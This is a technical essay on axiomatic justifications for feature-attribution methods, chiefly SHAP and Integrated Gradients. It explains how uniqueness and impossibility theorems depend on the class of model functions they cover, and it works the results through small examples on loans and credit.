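# How assumptions about the model class make or break axiomatic justifications of interpretability methods

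## Attribution methods, their axioms and the functions they explain

Interpretability research tries to explain what trained machine learning models do. Attribution methods, a large family of interpretability tools, explain single predictions by giving each feature of the input a score for its part in the model's output. A bank that has refused someone a loan might use one to report how much the applicant's income, age and credit history each affected the decision. The two best-known attribution methods are SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

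People often defend both methods with axioms. They list a few properties that any reasonable attribution should have, then prove that only one method has them all. Critics have used similar arguments to prove that no method with certain properties can do a job that users want. Each proof covers a stated set of functions, called the model class, and can fail for a different class.

For attribution, a trained network is a function with fixed weights that maps $n$ numbers to one number. The inputs may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, or the coordinates of the vectors (embeddings) that represent words in a language model. When a network has several outputs, such as one probability for each possible label, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) consider one output at a time in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. So the object to explain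 is a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$, or a box inside it, to the real numbers, together with one particular input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

The contribution of a feature such as income is defined only relative to a comparison point, called the baseline and written $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by noting that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent and asking what would have happened. Their baseline for an image classifier is an all-black image. Other common choices are the average of the data or a distribution of reference inputs, which SHAP uses.

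The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives each feature 1/2. With baseline $(1,0)$, the scores become 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ differs from its reference value. Both results are valid, since each explains the change in $f$ from a different baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, note that this freedom can be useful when explaining a loan decision, because a baseline with the same age as the applicant assigns all the attribution to features the applicant could change.

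### The axioms

Five axioms come up again and again. Write $\phi_i(f)$ for the score of feature $i$, with $x$ and $x'$ held fixed.

- Completeness: the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This gives their size a meaning, since a score of 0.2 then accounts for 0.2 of the change in output. Game theorists call the same property efficiency. If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over it replaces $f(x')$.
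- Linearity: $\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$ for any functions $f, g$ and numbers $a, b$. A random forest predicts by averaging many decision trees, and one would expect its attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions.
- Dummy: if changing feature $i$ never changes the output, whatever the other features are, then $\phi_i(f) = 0$. An auditor checking that a loan model ignores sex needs a feature the model ignores to score zero.
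- Symmetry: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then $\phi_i(f) = \phi_j(f)$. There is no ground for favouring one over the other.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Training can end at different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation should not depend on that accident.

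Several common methods violate at least one of these axioms. The plain gradient, probably the most obvious attribution method, satisfies the last four but violates completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at the input is zero and the feature gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Methods that pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can avoid this problem, but they violate implementation invariance.

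Completeness, dummy and symmetry can each be checked on a single function, but linearity relates a method's attributions for one function to its attributions for others, so it constrains the method only if the class contains those other functions. The literature also uses the name for more than one condition. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses "linear" for the narrower requirement that, when $f$ is a sum of functions of one feature each, the score of feature $j$ should equal the score it would receive if its summand were the whole function. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity in the wider sense also meets this requirement, provided the class contains the separate summands.

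### Two formulas and one disagreement

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way of sharing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. To apply it to a model, treat the features as players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$ be the output when the features in $S$ take their actual values and all the others stay at the baseline, where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. Then

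$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output when that feature switches from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the features can be switched one by one. In the formula, the bracket is the change in output when $i$ switches after the features in $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. Sundararajan and Najmi call this single-baseline version Baseline Shapley.

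IG moves all the features at once, along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

IG averages the function's slope with respect to feature $i$ along the line, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 50 gradient evaluations more than enough to come within 5% of it. The rule is older than deep learning. Economists use it to share costs and derive it from Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), which studies games in which no single player carries weight. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how the rule relates to ordinary Shapley values. If each feature's change is divided into $m$ small steps and every step is treated as a separate player, the Shapley values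 of a feature's steps add up to a total that, for a smooth function, approaches the feature's IG score as $m$ grows.

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the output goes from 0 to 1, so the total to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1.

For IG, the partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$. On the line, both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivatives become $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, and

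$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The Shapley value depends only on $f(0,0)$, $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$, which are all 0, and $f(1,1)$, which is 1. If $x_1$ switches from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ also switches, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

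The two formulas give different attributions even though both satisfy five sensible axioms. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. Both formulas are linear in $f$, and both give zero to a feature that $f$ ignores, because the derivative in one and the jump in the other are then always zero. Both satisfy symmetry, though that axiom doesn't constrain the attributions for this function, since swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes it. Both also satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the function.

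The two methods differ because they evaluate the function at different points. The Shapley value uses only the corners of the square between baseline and input, where $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are equal, so the exponent has no effect. IG uses the diagonal, where the two functions differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule for a product of powers with a zero baseline. IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that appear. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2. They find the equal split naive, but there is some case for it, since resetting either feature to zero removes the entire output, whatever the exponent.

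Nor is the disagreement peculiar to products. For the cube of a sum, $(x_1+x_2)^3$, at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi report 180 and 36 for IG against 170 and 46 for Baseline Shapley. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the same point, $x_2$ is the smaller number all along the line, so IG gives it the full output of 1, whereas the Shapley formula gives each feature 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this last case, but those figures do not follow from their definition of $v$, under which $\min(5,0)$ and $\min(0,1)$ are both zero.)

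### What the theorems claim

Any weighted average of IG and the Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms, so infinitely many methods do. The even mixture, for example, gives $(\tfrac{7}{12}, \tfrac{5}{12})$ on the example above. A uniqueness theorem proves that exactly one method satisfies a given set of axioms on a given class of functions, so for functions of continuous features it needs a further axiom. One such axiom is proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. On the cube of a sum, IG satisfies proportionality because its scores, 180 and 36, are in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values, while the Shapley value violates it.

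Shapley's own uniqueness theorem is consistent with this, even though it uses only efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, because it covers a different class of functions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states the theorem for functions on coalitions of players. A player is either in a coalition or out of it, with nothing in between, so there is no diagonal for a rival method to use.

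Changing the axioms can also change which method uniquely satisfies them. *ESENSC* (2026) contains a uniqueness theorem whose axioms single out a method other than SHAP. With four or more features, SHAP satisfies all of these axioms except the one the paper calls information parsimony.

An impossibility theorem states that no method of a given kind meets a given set of demands on a given class. The best-known one for attribution is due to Bilodeau and colleagues. It concerns an end-task, meaning the question a user wants to answer with the scores, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. They prove that on a rich enough class, no complete and linear method lets the user do better than guessing in the worst case. For example, with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness forces a score of 1 for both $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, but at the input the first function is rising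 and the second is falling.

Uniqueness and impossibility theorems both require something to hold for every function in a class $\mathcal{F}$. In a uniqueness theorem, this requirement is part of the axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, define completeness as an equation that holds for all models $f \in \mathcal{F}$. In an impossibility theorem, the user's inference has to be right for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, so two functions with the same scores and opposite behaviour are enough to make it fail. No such pair exists if the class contains only linear functions, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues say that an impossibility result must put some condition on the class.

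### The classes that recur

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, interpret the model class as the user's background knowledge, meaning what the user can rule out about the model before seeing any explanation. Six classes appear throughout the literature on these theorems.

A linear function is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. An additive function is a sum of functions of one feature each, so it can be nonlinear in each feature but has no interactions between features. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are real-analytic in their input embeddings when they use smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU.

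A piecewise linear function is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that networks built from the ReLU activation function, $\max(0, t)$, compute exactly these functions. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant $L$, its outputs at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The example $x_1^2x_2$ is real-analytic, and on the unit square it is Lipschitz with $L = \sqrt{5}$, but it is neither additive nor piecewise linear.

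A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to single features ("is income above 30,000?") and returns a constant for each pattern of results. Its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one input. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. Baseline Shapley works on trees, but IG does not, because the gradients it adds up are zero wherever they exist.

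## How enlarging or shrinking the class of functions changes an axiomatic result

Economists who design rules for voting or dividing resources also distinguish axioms about single cases, like completeness, from axioms that connect several cases, like linearity. Thomson (2023), in *Axiom Content*, calls an axiom punctual if it concerns one problem at a time and relational if it concerns how a rule should respond when the problem changes. Bardier (2025), in *The probability of satisfying axioms*, defines both formally. A punctual axiom assigns a set of admissible outcomes to each instance, and a rule satisfies it if the outcome for every instance lies in that instance's set. A relational axiom does the same for lists of $K$ instances and lists of $K$ outcomes.

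For attribution, an instance is a model with its input and baseline, and an outcome is a list of scores. Completeness, dummy and symmetry are single-function axioms. Linearity is relational with $K = 3$, because it connects $f$, $g$ and $af + bg$. The monotonicity axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use has $K = 2$, because it compares $f$ with $g$. If the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ never exceeds that of $g$ between the baseline and the input, then the score of $i$ per unit of change in the feature must be no greater for $f$ than for $g$.

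Below, linearity applies whenever $f$, $g$ and $af + bg$ all belong to the class. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a stricter version, which requires the class to contain every weighted sum of its members. Decision trees of limited depth do not meet that condition, since the sum of two trees can need a deeper tree.

### Which results survive a change of class

If a method satisfies some axioms on a large class, it also satisfies them on any smaller class inside it, because everything the axioms require on the smaller class they also require on the larger one. So if no method satisfies the axioms on a class, none does on any larger class containing it. According to Bardier, the standard response to incompatible axioms in economic design is to look for a smaller domain on which they are compatible. Arrow's theorem on voting is the famous case. Readers then have to judge whether the smaller domain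 suits their problem.

Some impossibility results depend on very few functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider a version of completeness without a baseline, in which the scores must sum to $f(x)$. This axiom conflicts with dummy if the class contains even one nonzero constant function. For the constant function 5, dummy requires every score to be zero, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 5. There is no conflict for weighted sums with no constant term, because the scores $w_ix_i$ satisfy both axioms. However, most neural networks have bias terms, and such a network computes a constant if all its other weights are zero.

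Taimeskhanov and Garreau's other example needs a relational axiom, a stronger form of symmetry under which features the model treats interchangeably get equal scores even when their values differ. For the input $(1,0)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, completeness and dummy give scores of $(1,0)$ for the function $x_1$ and $(0,0)$ for the function $x_2$. Linearity then gives $(1,0)$ for $x_1 + x_2$, but strong symmetry requires $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their proof uses step functions, but these linear ones work just as well. The axioms are compatible on the class of multiples of $x_1x_2$, where an equal split satisfies all of them.

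The effect on uniqueness is less predictable. A larger class lets relational axioms connect more functions, but it also contains more functions that need scores. A smaller class makes the axioms easier to satisfy, but it may lack the auxiliary functions that a uniqueness proof uses to rule out other methods. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) reports an example from the economist J. Redekop. In cost sharing, a uniqueness theorem for the Shapley formula relies partly on an axiom that raising a feature's value must not lower its score if the function never falls as that feature rises. The rule behind IG violates this axiom in general but satisfies it whenever marginal costs are increasing, so on that subclass the same axioms admit both methods. The two methods still differ there, for example on $x_1^2x_2$.

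A larger class can also contain functions for which a method's formula is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line from baseline to input, so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it. IG is therefore undefined for this input and baseline, while Baseline Shapley gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

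### Three small classes

In a small class, we can see which functions an axiomatic result depends on. The examples below use the input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, and start from the axioms of completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry.

For the additive function $9x_1 + x_2$, dummy and completeness give attributions of $(9,0)$ for the summand $9x_1$ and $(0,1)$ for $x_2$, which sum to $(9,1)$ by linearity. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the same steps work for any additive function, so all methods that satisfy these three axioms agree on this class, and symmetry isn't needed to choose between them.

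Even here, the result depends on the class containing the summands. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a method that gives zero to dummy features and divides the total equally among the rest. For $9x_1 + x_2$ it gives $(5,5)$, ignoring the coefficients. These scores satisfy completeness, dummy and symmetry, and only linearity excludes them, because the scores for $9x_1$ and $x_2$ are $(9,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which add up to $(9,1)$. If the class contained only $9x_1 + x_2$, $(5,5)$ would be admissible.

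**The span of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$.** This class contains every function $ax_1 + bx_2 + cx_1^2x_2$. Dummy and completeness again fix the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. For $x_1^2x_2$, completeness requires only that the two scores sum to 1, so they are $(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ for some number $\lambda$. By linearity, the general function gets

$$\phi = \bigl(a + c\lambda,\; b + c(1-\lambda)\bigr).$$

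Every value of $\lambda$ satisfies symmetry, including $\tfrac23$ for IG and $\tfrac12$ for the Shapley value. The axiom applies only when swapping the features leaves the function unchanged, which requires $a = b$ and $c = 0$, so it never applies to a function with an interaction.

Even $\lambda = 5$ satisfies the axioms, giving scores of $(5,-4)$, although $x_1^2x_2$ never decreases on the unit square when either feature increases. Cost-sharing theorems exclude such splits by considering only non-decreasing functions and non-negative shares. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), found that several uniqueness claims for attribution had applied these theorems to a larger class of functions, where scores may be negative, without requiring non-negative scores for non-decreasing functions. Adding that requirement as an axiom restricts $\lambda$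 to the range from 0 to 1.

Enlarging the class does not always determine $\lambda$. Suppose the class also contains $x_1x_2^2$, with scores $(\mu, 1-\mu)$. The sum $x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2$ is symmetric and has a total of 2, so each feature must get 1, which requires $\lambda + \mu = 1$. The new function adds one equation but also one unknown, so $\lambda$ can still take any value it could before.

Adding $x_1^3$ instead determines $\lambda$ if the axioms include symmetric monotonicity, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's extension of monotonicity to comparisons between different features, under which equal slopes imply equal scores per unit of change. The slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which is also the slope of $\tfrac13x_1^3$ in $x_1$. Since $\tfrac13x_1^3$ depends on one feature, completeness and dummy already give that feature $\tfrac13$, so the new function adds an equation but no unknown.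 Therefore $x_2$ must get $\tfrac13$ in $x_1^2x_2$, and $\lambda = \tfrac23$, the IG split. Without the new function, symmetric monotonicity allows every $\lambda$ from 0 to about 0.83, including the Shapley split.

If each feature can only be 0 or 1, then $x_1^2 = x_1$, so $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are the same function. Swapping the features no longer changes this function, so symmetry forces the attribution $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This is the setting of Shapley's theorem, which also holds on some restricted classes of games. IG isn't well defined on this class because it would give $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ for the formula $x_1^2x_2$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $x_1x_2$.

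For continuous features, IG and Shapley agree on $x_1x_2$ but not on $x_1^2x_2$, because they weight the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ differently over the square. This derivative measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. The IG score of $x_2$ is $f(0,1) - f(0,0)$ plus the integral of the mixed derivative over the half of the square above the diagonal. The Shapley score is $f(0,1) - f(0,0)$ plus half the integral over the whole square. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so both methods give $x_2$ a score of $\tfrac12$. For $x_1^2x_2$ it is $2x_1$, which is larger below the diagonal than above it, so IG gives $\tfrac13$ and Shapley gives $\tfrac12$.

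Sun and Sundararajan turn this into a theorem. They call a function multilinear if it is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one. IG and the Shapley value agree on a function for every input and baseline exactly when it is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. On multilinear functions they also prove uniqueness, from completeness, dummy and four further axioms:

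- the scores of a sum of functions are the sums of their scores
- relabelling the features relabels the scores
- the units and zero points of the features do not matter
- a feature's score never has the wrong sign when the function is non-decreasing in that feature.

On the smaller class, proving uniqueness does not require proportionality, an axiom that separates IG from the Shapley value on larger classes. So shrinking the class can make uniqueness easier or harder to prove. It can be harder because the smaller class excludes functions on which other methods would violate the axioms, and easier because it also excludes functions on which those methods could give different attributions.

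### Why functions nobody trained should matter

A loan applicant wants to know about the model that refused the loan. But the argument for giving $x_1$ two thirds of the credit in $x_1^2x_2$ relied on $x_1^3$, a function that nobody may ever have trained. Why should the explanation of one model depend on what the method does with another?

Game theorists have long had a similar doubt about additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. The sum of two games may not be a game that anyone plays. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman make a related complaint about Shapley values, which are computed from submodels that each use only some of the features. They see no reason to care how an importance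 measure behaves on these submodels, most of which predict badly. Sun and Sundararajan point out that the function is already known when someone chooses a method. A theorem about all functions may therefore not settle the choice, because two methods can both satisfy the axioms on that function.

Sometimes the other functions are parts of the model, like the trees in a random forest. Frye, Feige and Rowat, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), interpret linearity as a rule about such ensembles. The last layer of a neural network is often a weighted sum of the units before it, which are also functions of the input. Linearity also helps when a bank replaces a model, because the change in each feature's score equals that feature's score for the function obtained by subtracting the old model from the new one.

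I think a broader defence is available, though, and it starts from the fact that people compare attributions.

A score for income is more informative when compared with the score for age or with last year's score for income. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) argues that such comparisons are unreliable without consistency, a relational axiom close to monotonicity. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the feature's score must not fall.

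They illustrate this with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. Model A predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. With equal numbers of patients in the four groups, the average predictions are 20 and 25. The older Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Model A tests fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40. Model B tests cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets only 25, even though it has a larger effect in this model. SHAP instead raises cough's credit from 30 in Model A to 35 in Model B.

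Relational axioms also limit the freedom to choose attribution rules that favour particular features. A bank that could pick a new rule for every model could satisfy completeness each time and still shift credit away from any feature whose influence it wanted to hide.

But consistency doesn't single out one method. If both trees tested cough first, the Saabas scores for cough would be 20 and 25, which is consistent. Cough's score falls in the example because the order of the tests changes, so implementation invariance would already have excluded the Saabas method. Any method that switches the features in one fixed order satisfies consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with $x_1x_2x_3$ when all three features equal 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a third, but a method that gives all the credit to the third feature is also consistent and complete. Excluding that method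 requires symmetry, because the three features play the same role in the function.

The defence also applies only to comparisons people make. A bank may compare this year's model with last year's, but it is unlikely to compare either with $x_1^3$. Instead of treating axioms as all-or-nothing, Bardier proposes measuring the probability that a rule satisfies an axiom, given how often each instance occurs. Applied to attribution, this would give most weight to the models people use. A uniqueness proof doesn't weight models by how often they are used. If the comparison with $x_1^3$ is dropped as improbable, every $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.83 is admissible again.

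The function class in an impossibility theorem needs a different, easier defence. These theorems concern a user who sees the scores but doesn't know how the model behaves elsewhere, so any function in the class that fits what the user knows could be the trained model.

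## The uniqueness of the Shapley value and what SHAP inherits from it

Most claims that SHAP is the only attribution method with certain properties go back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem, which is about cooperative games, not models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the claim in its usual short form, that only the Shapley value framework satisfies efficiency, symmetry, "uninformativeness" (dummy) and additivity. How far the theorem supports SHAP depends on which class of games the axioms apply to and how a model is turned into a game, and the short form omits both.

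### Shapley's proof

A game assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For a model with a single baseline, $v(S)$ is the change in output when the features in $S$ switch from their baseline values to their actual ones.

The proof starts with unanimity games. For a non-empty set $T$ of players, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. Three of the axioms determine the scores for any multiple $c\,u_T$. Players outside $T$ never change the worth of a coalition, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal scores. The efficiency axiom requires the scores to sum to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

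Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, argues by counting: a game with $n$ players is a list of $2^n - 1$ numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and there are equally many unanimity games, none of which is a combination of the others. The weights are

$$c_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Additivity then lets us add up the scores, so player $i$ gets $\sum_{T \ni i} c_T/|T|$. This is another way of writing the Shapley value.

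Suppose an applicant's credit score rises by 10 points when only income switches to its actual value, by 20 when only payment history does, and by 50 when both do. With income as player 1 and history as player 2,

$$v = 10\,u_{\{1\}} + 20\,u_{\{2\}} + 20\,u_{\{1,2\}}.$$

The last weight is $50 - 10 - 20 = 20$, the part of the rise that occurs only when both features switch. Income gets 10 from the first game and half of the 20 from the third, or 20 in total. History gets 20 from the second game and the other 10 from the third, or 30 in total. Averaging over orders gives the same result, since income adds 10 points if it switches first and 30 if it switches second.

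### The other games the proof needs

The proof uses three games besides $v$, and with ten features it could use 1,023. This raises the earlier doubt about functions nobody trained, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) gives a good answer. It shows that the axioms need to hold only on the games we can build by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$. In a subgame, only the players in some set $S$ count, so a coalition $T$ is worth $v(S \cap T)$. For a model with a single baseline, we get this game by freezing every feature outside $S$ at its baseline value.

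In the example, freezing history leaves $10\,u_{\{1\}}$, freezing income leaves $20\,u_{\{2\}}$, and subtracting both from $v$ leaves $20\,u_{\{1,2\}}$. All three pieces come from one model with some of its inputs held fixed, so they are much harder to dismiss as irrelevant than an unrelated function such as $x_1^3$.

*Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) describes another derivation that uses the subgames, developed by Hart and Mas-Colell. Each game gets a single number $P$, its potential, and a player's score is the drop in potential when that player leaves. The only requirement is that the scores sum to the worth of the full coalition. With no players $P$ is 0, so with income alone it is 10 and with history alone 20. With both, $(P - 20) + (P - 10) = 50$, so $P = 40$, and the scores are again 20 and 30. The derivation does not use symmetry, dummy or additivity, though requiring all the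 scores to come from one potential is a strong assumption.

If we instead apply the axioms to a fixed class of games, they can fail to determine the scores. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value on monotone games, where adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, but not on strictly monotone games, where adding a player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no dummy players, so the dummy axiom never applies. Dividing the total equally, which gives 25 points each in the credit example, then satisfies all the axioms. To rule this out, the class must contain games in which some player contributes nothing.

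Voting games, also called simple games, cause a different problem. Every coalition either wins, with worth 1, or loses, with worth 0. A model that approves or refuses loans can produce such a game. If the full coalition wins in each of two simple games, it is worth 2 in their sum, so the sum is not a simple game and additivity does not apply.

Consider a lender who approves applicants with good income and either good savings or good history. The Shapley value gives income $\tfrac23$ and the other two features $\tfrac16$ each. But giving each feature $\tfrac13$ also satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, because savings and history are interchangeable and get equal scores, and every feature affects some decisions. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) uses games of this form to show that these three axioms do not determine the scores.

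Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, proved that Shapley's axioms determine the scores on the class of all simple games but not on the monotone ones, where a variant of one axiom restores uniqueness. The variant is called transfer:

$$\phi(v \vee w) + \phi(v \wedge w) = \phi(v) + \phi(w).$$

A coalition wins in $v \vee w$ if it wins in at least one of the two games, and in $v \wedge w$ if it wins in both. These two games add up to $v + w$, and Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, describe transfer as additivity adapted to simple games. The lender's rule is $u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3\}}$, and the corresponding $\wedge$ game is $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$. Its scores must therefore be

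$$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0) + (\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12) - (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13) = (\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16).$$

Transfer is unnecessary on the class of all simple games because the class includes strange lending rules, such as one that approves only applicants with good income, good history and poor savings. Adding that rule to $u_{\{1,2\}}$ gives the lender's rule, and adding it to $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$ gives $u_{\{1,3\}}$, so ordinary additivity is enough. Once we exclude such rules, we need transfer as a new axiom.

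Malawski finds the transfer axiom mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation, and game theorists have said much the same about additivity. Abe reports an equivalent form that is easier to interpret, in which making the same losing coalitions win changes the scores by the same amount, whatever the game was before. For the lender, relaxing the rule for the same combinations of features would always have the same effect on the scores.

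### Monotonicity in place of linearity

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces linearity and dummy with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as high in the first game. A player who makes the same contributions in two games must therefore get the same score in both. Dummy follows because a player who contributes nothing to any coalition must get the same score as in the game where every coalition is worth zero, and symmetry and efficiency give every player zero in that game.

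In the credit example, income contributes 10 on its own and 30 after history. It makes the same contributions in a second game where each feature alone is worth 10 and the two together are worth 40. The features are interchangeable in that game, so each gets 20. Income must therefore also get 20 in the credit example, which leaves 30 for history.

With more players, Pintér's version of the proof uses a chain of games, each making one more player interchangeable with the others. Pintér shows that the chain can stay inside several of the usual classes, including the strictly monotone games, on which Shapley's axioms do not determine a unique value. Equal division is ruled out because it gives income 25 in the first game and 20 in the second, although income's contributions are the same in both.

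Additivity now comes out as a consequence, which Hart calls surprising.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for SHAP uses Young's approach. Its axioms are local accuracy (efficiency), missingness (a counterpart of dummy) and consistency (strong monotonicity). The theorem holds once we add symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee wrongly claim is redundant. The fixed-order method described earlier, which Sundararajan and Najmi use as a counterexample, shows that the other axioms don't imply it.

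Sundararajan and Najmi find a more serious gap in Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks that applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. If it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The Shapley value of the whole function gives each input $\tfrac13$. So the uniqueness result does not carry over to Deep SHAP, even though it applies the Shapley value at every step, and here its scores violate both symmetry and implementation invariance.

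### One model, several games

So far we have taken the game as given. With a model, someone has to define what the output would be if only some of the features were present, and there are three common ways to define it.

- Single baseline: the absent features take their values from one reference input.
- Marginal averaging: the absent features take values from the data, whatever the present features are, and $v(S)$ is the average output. The literature also calls this interventional.
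- Conditional averaging: $v(S)$ is the average output over only those cases that match the input on the features in $S$.

Suppose a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ approves everyone with a steady job ($x_1 = 1$) and ignores whether they live in a wealthy district ($x_2 = 1$). In the population, 40% have a steady job and live in a wealthy district, 40% have neither, 10% have only the job, and 10% have only the district. The applicant has both.

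| Game | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Score of job | Score of district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

(To match Shapley's definition, subtract $v(\emptyset)$ from every entry in its row. The scores stay the same.)

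In the last row, the district gets credit because it is evidence about the job. Of the people in wealthy districts, 80% have steady jobs, so learning that someone lives in one raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. The district is therefore not a dummy player in this game, and Shapley's theorem holds. But the model ignores the district, so the method violates the dummy axiom when that axiom is applied to models.

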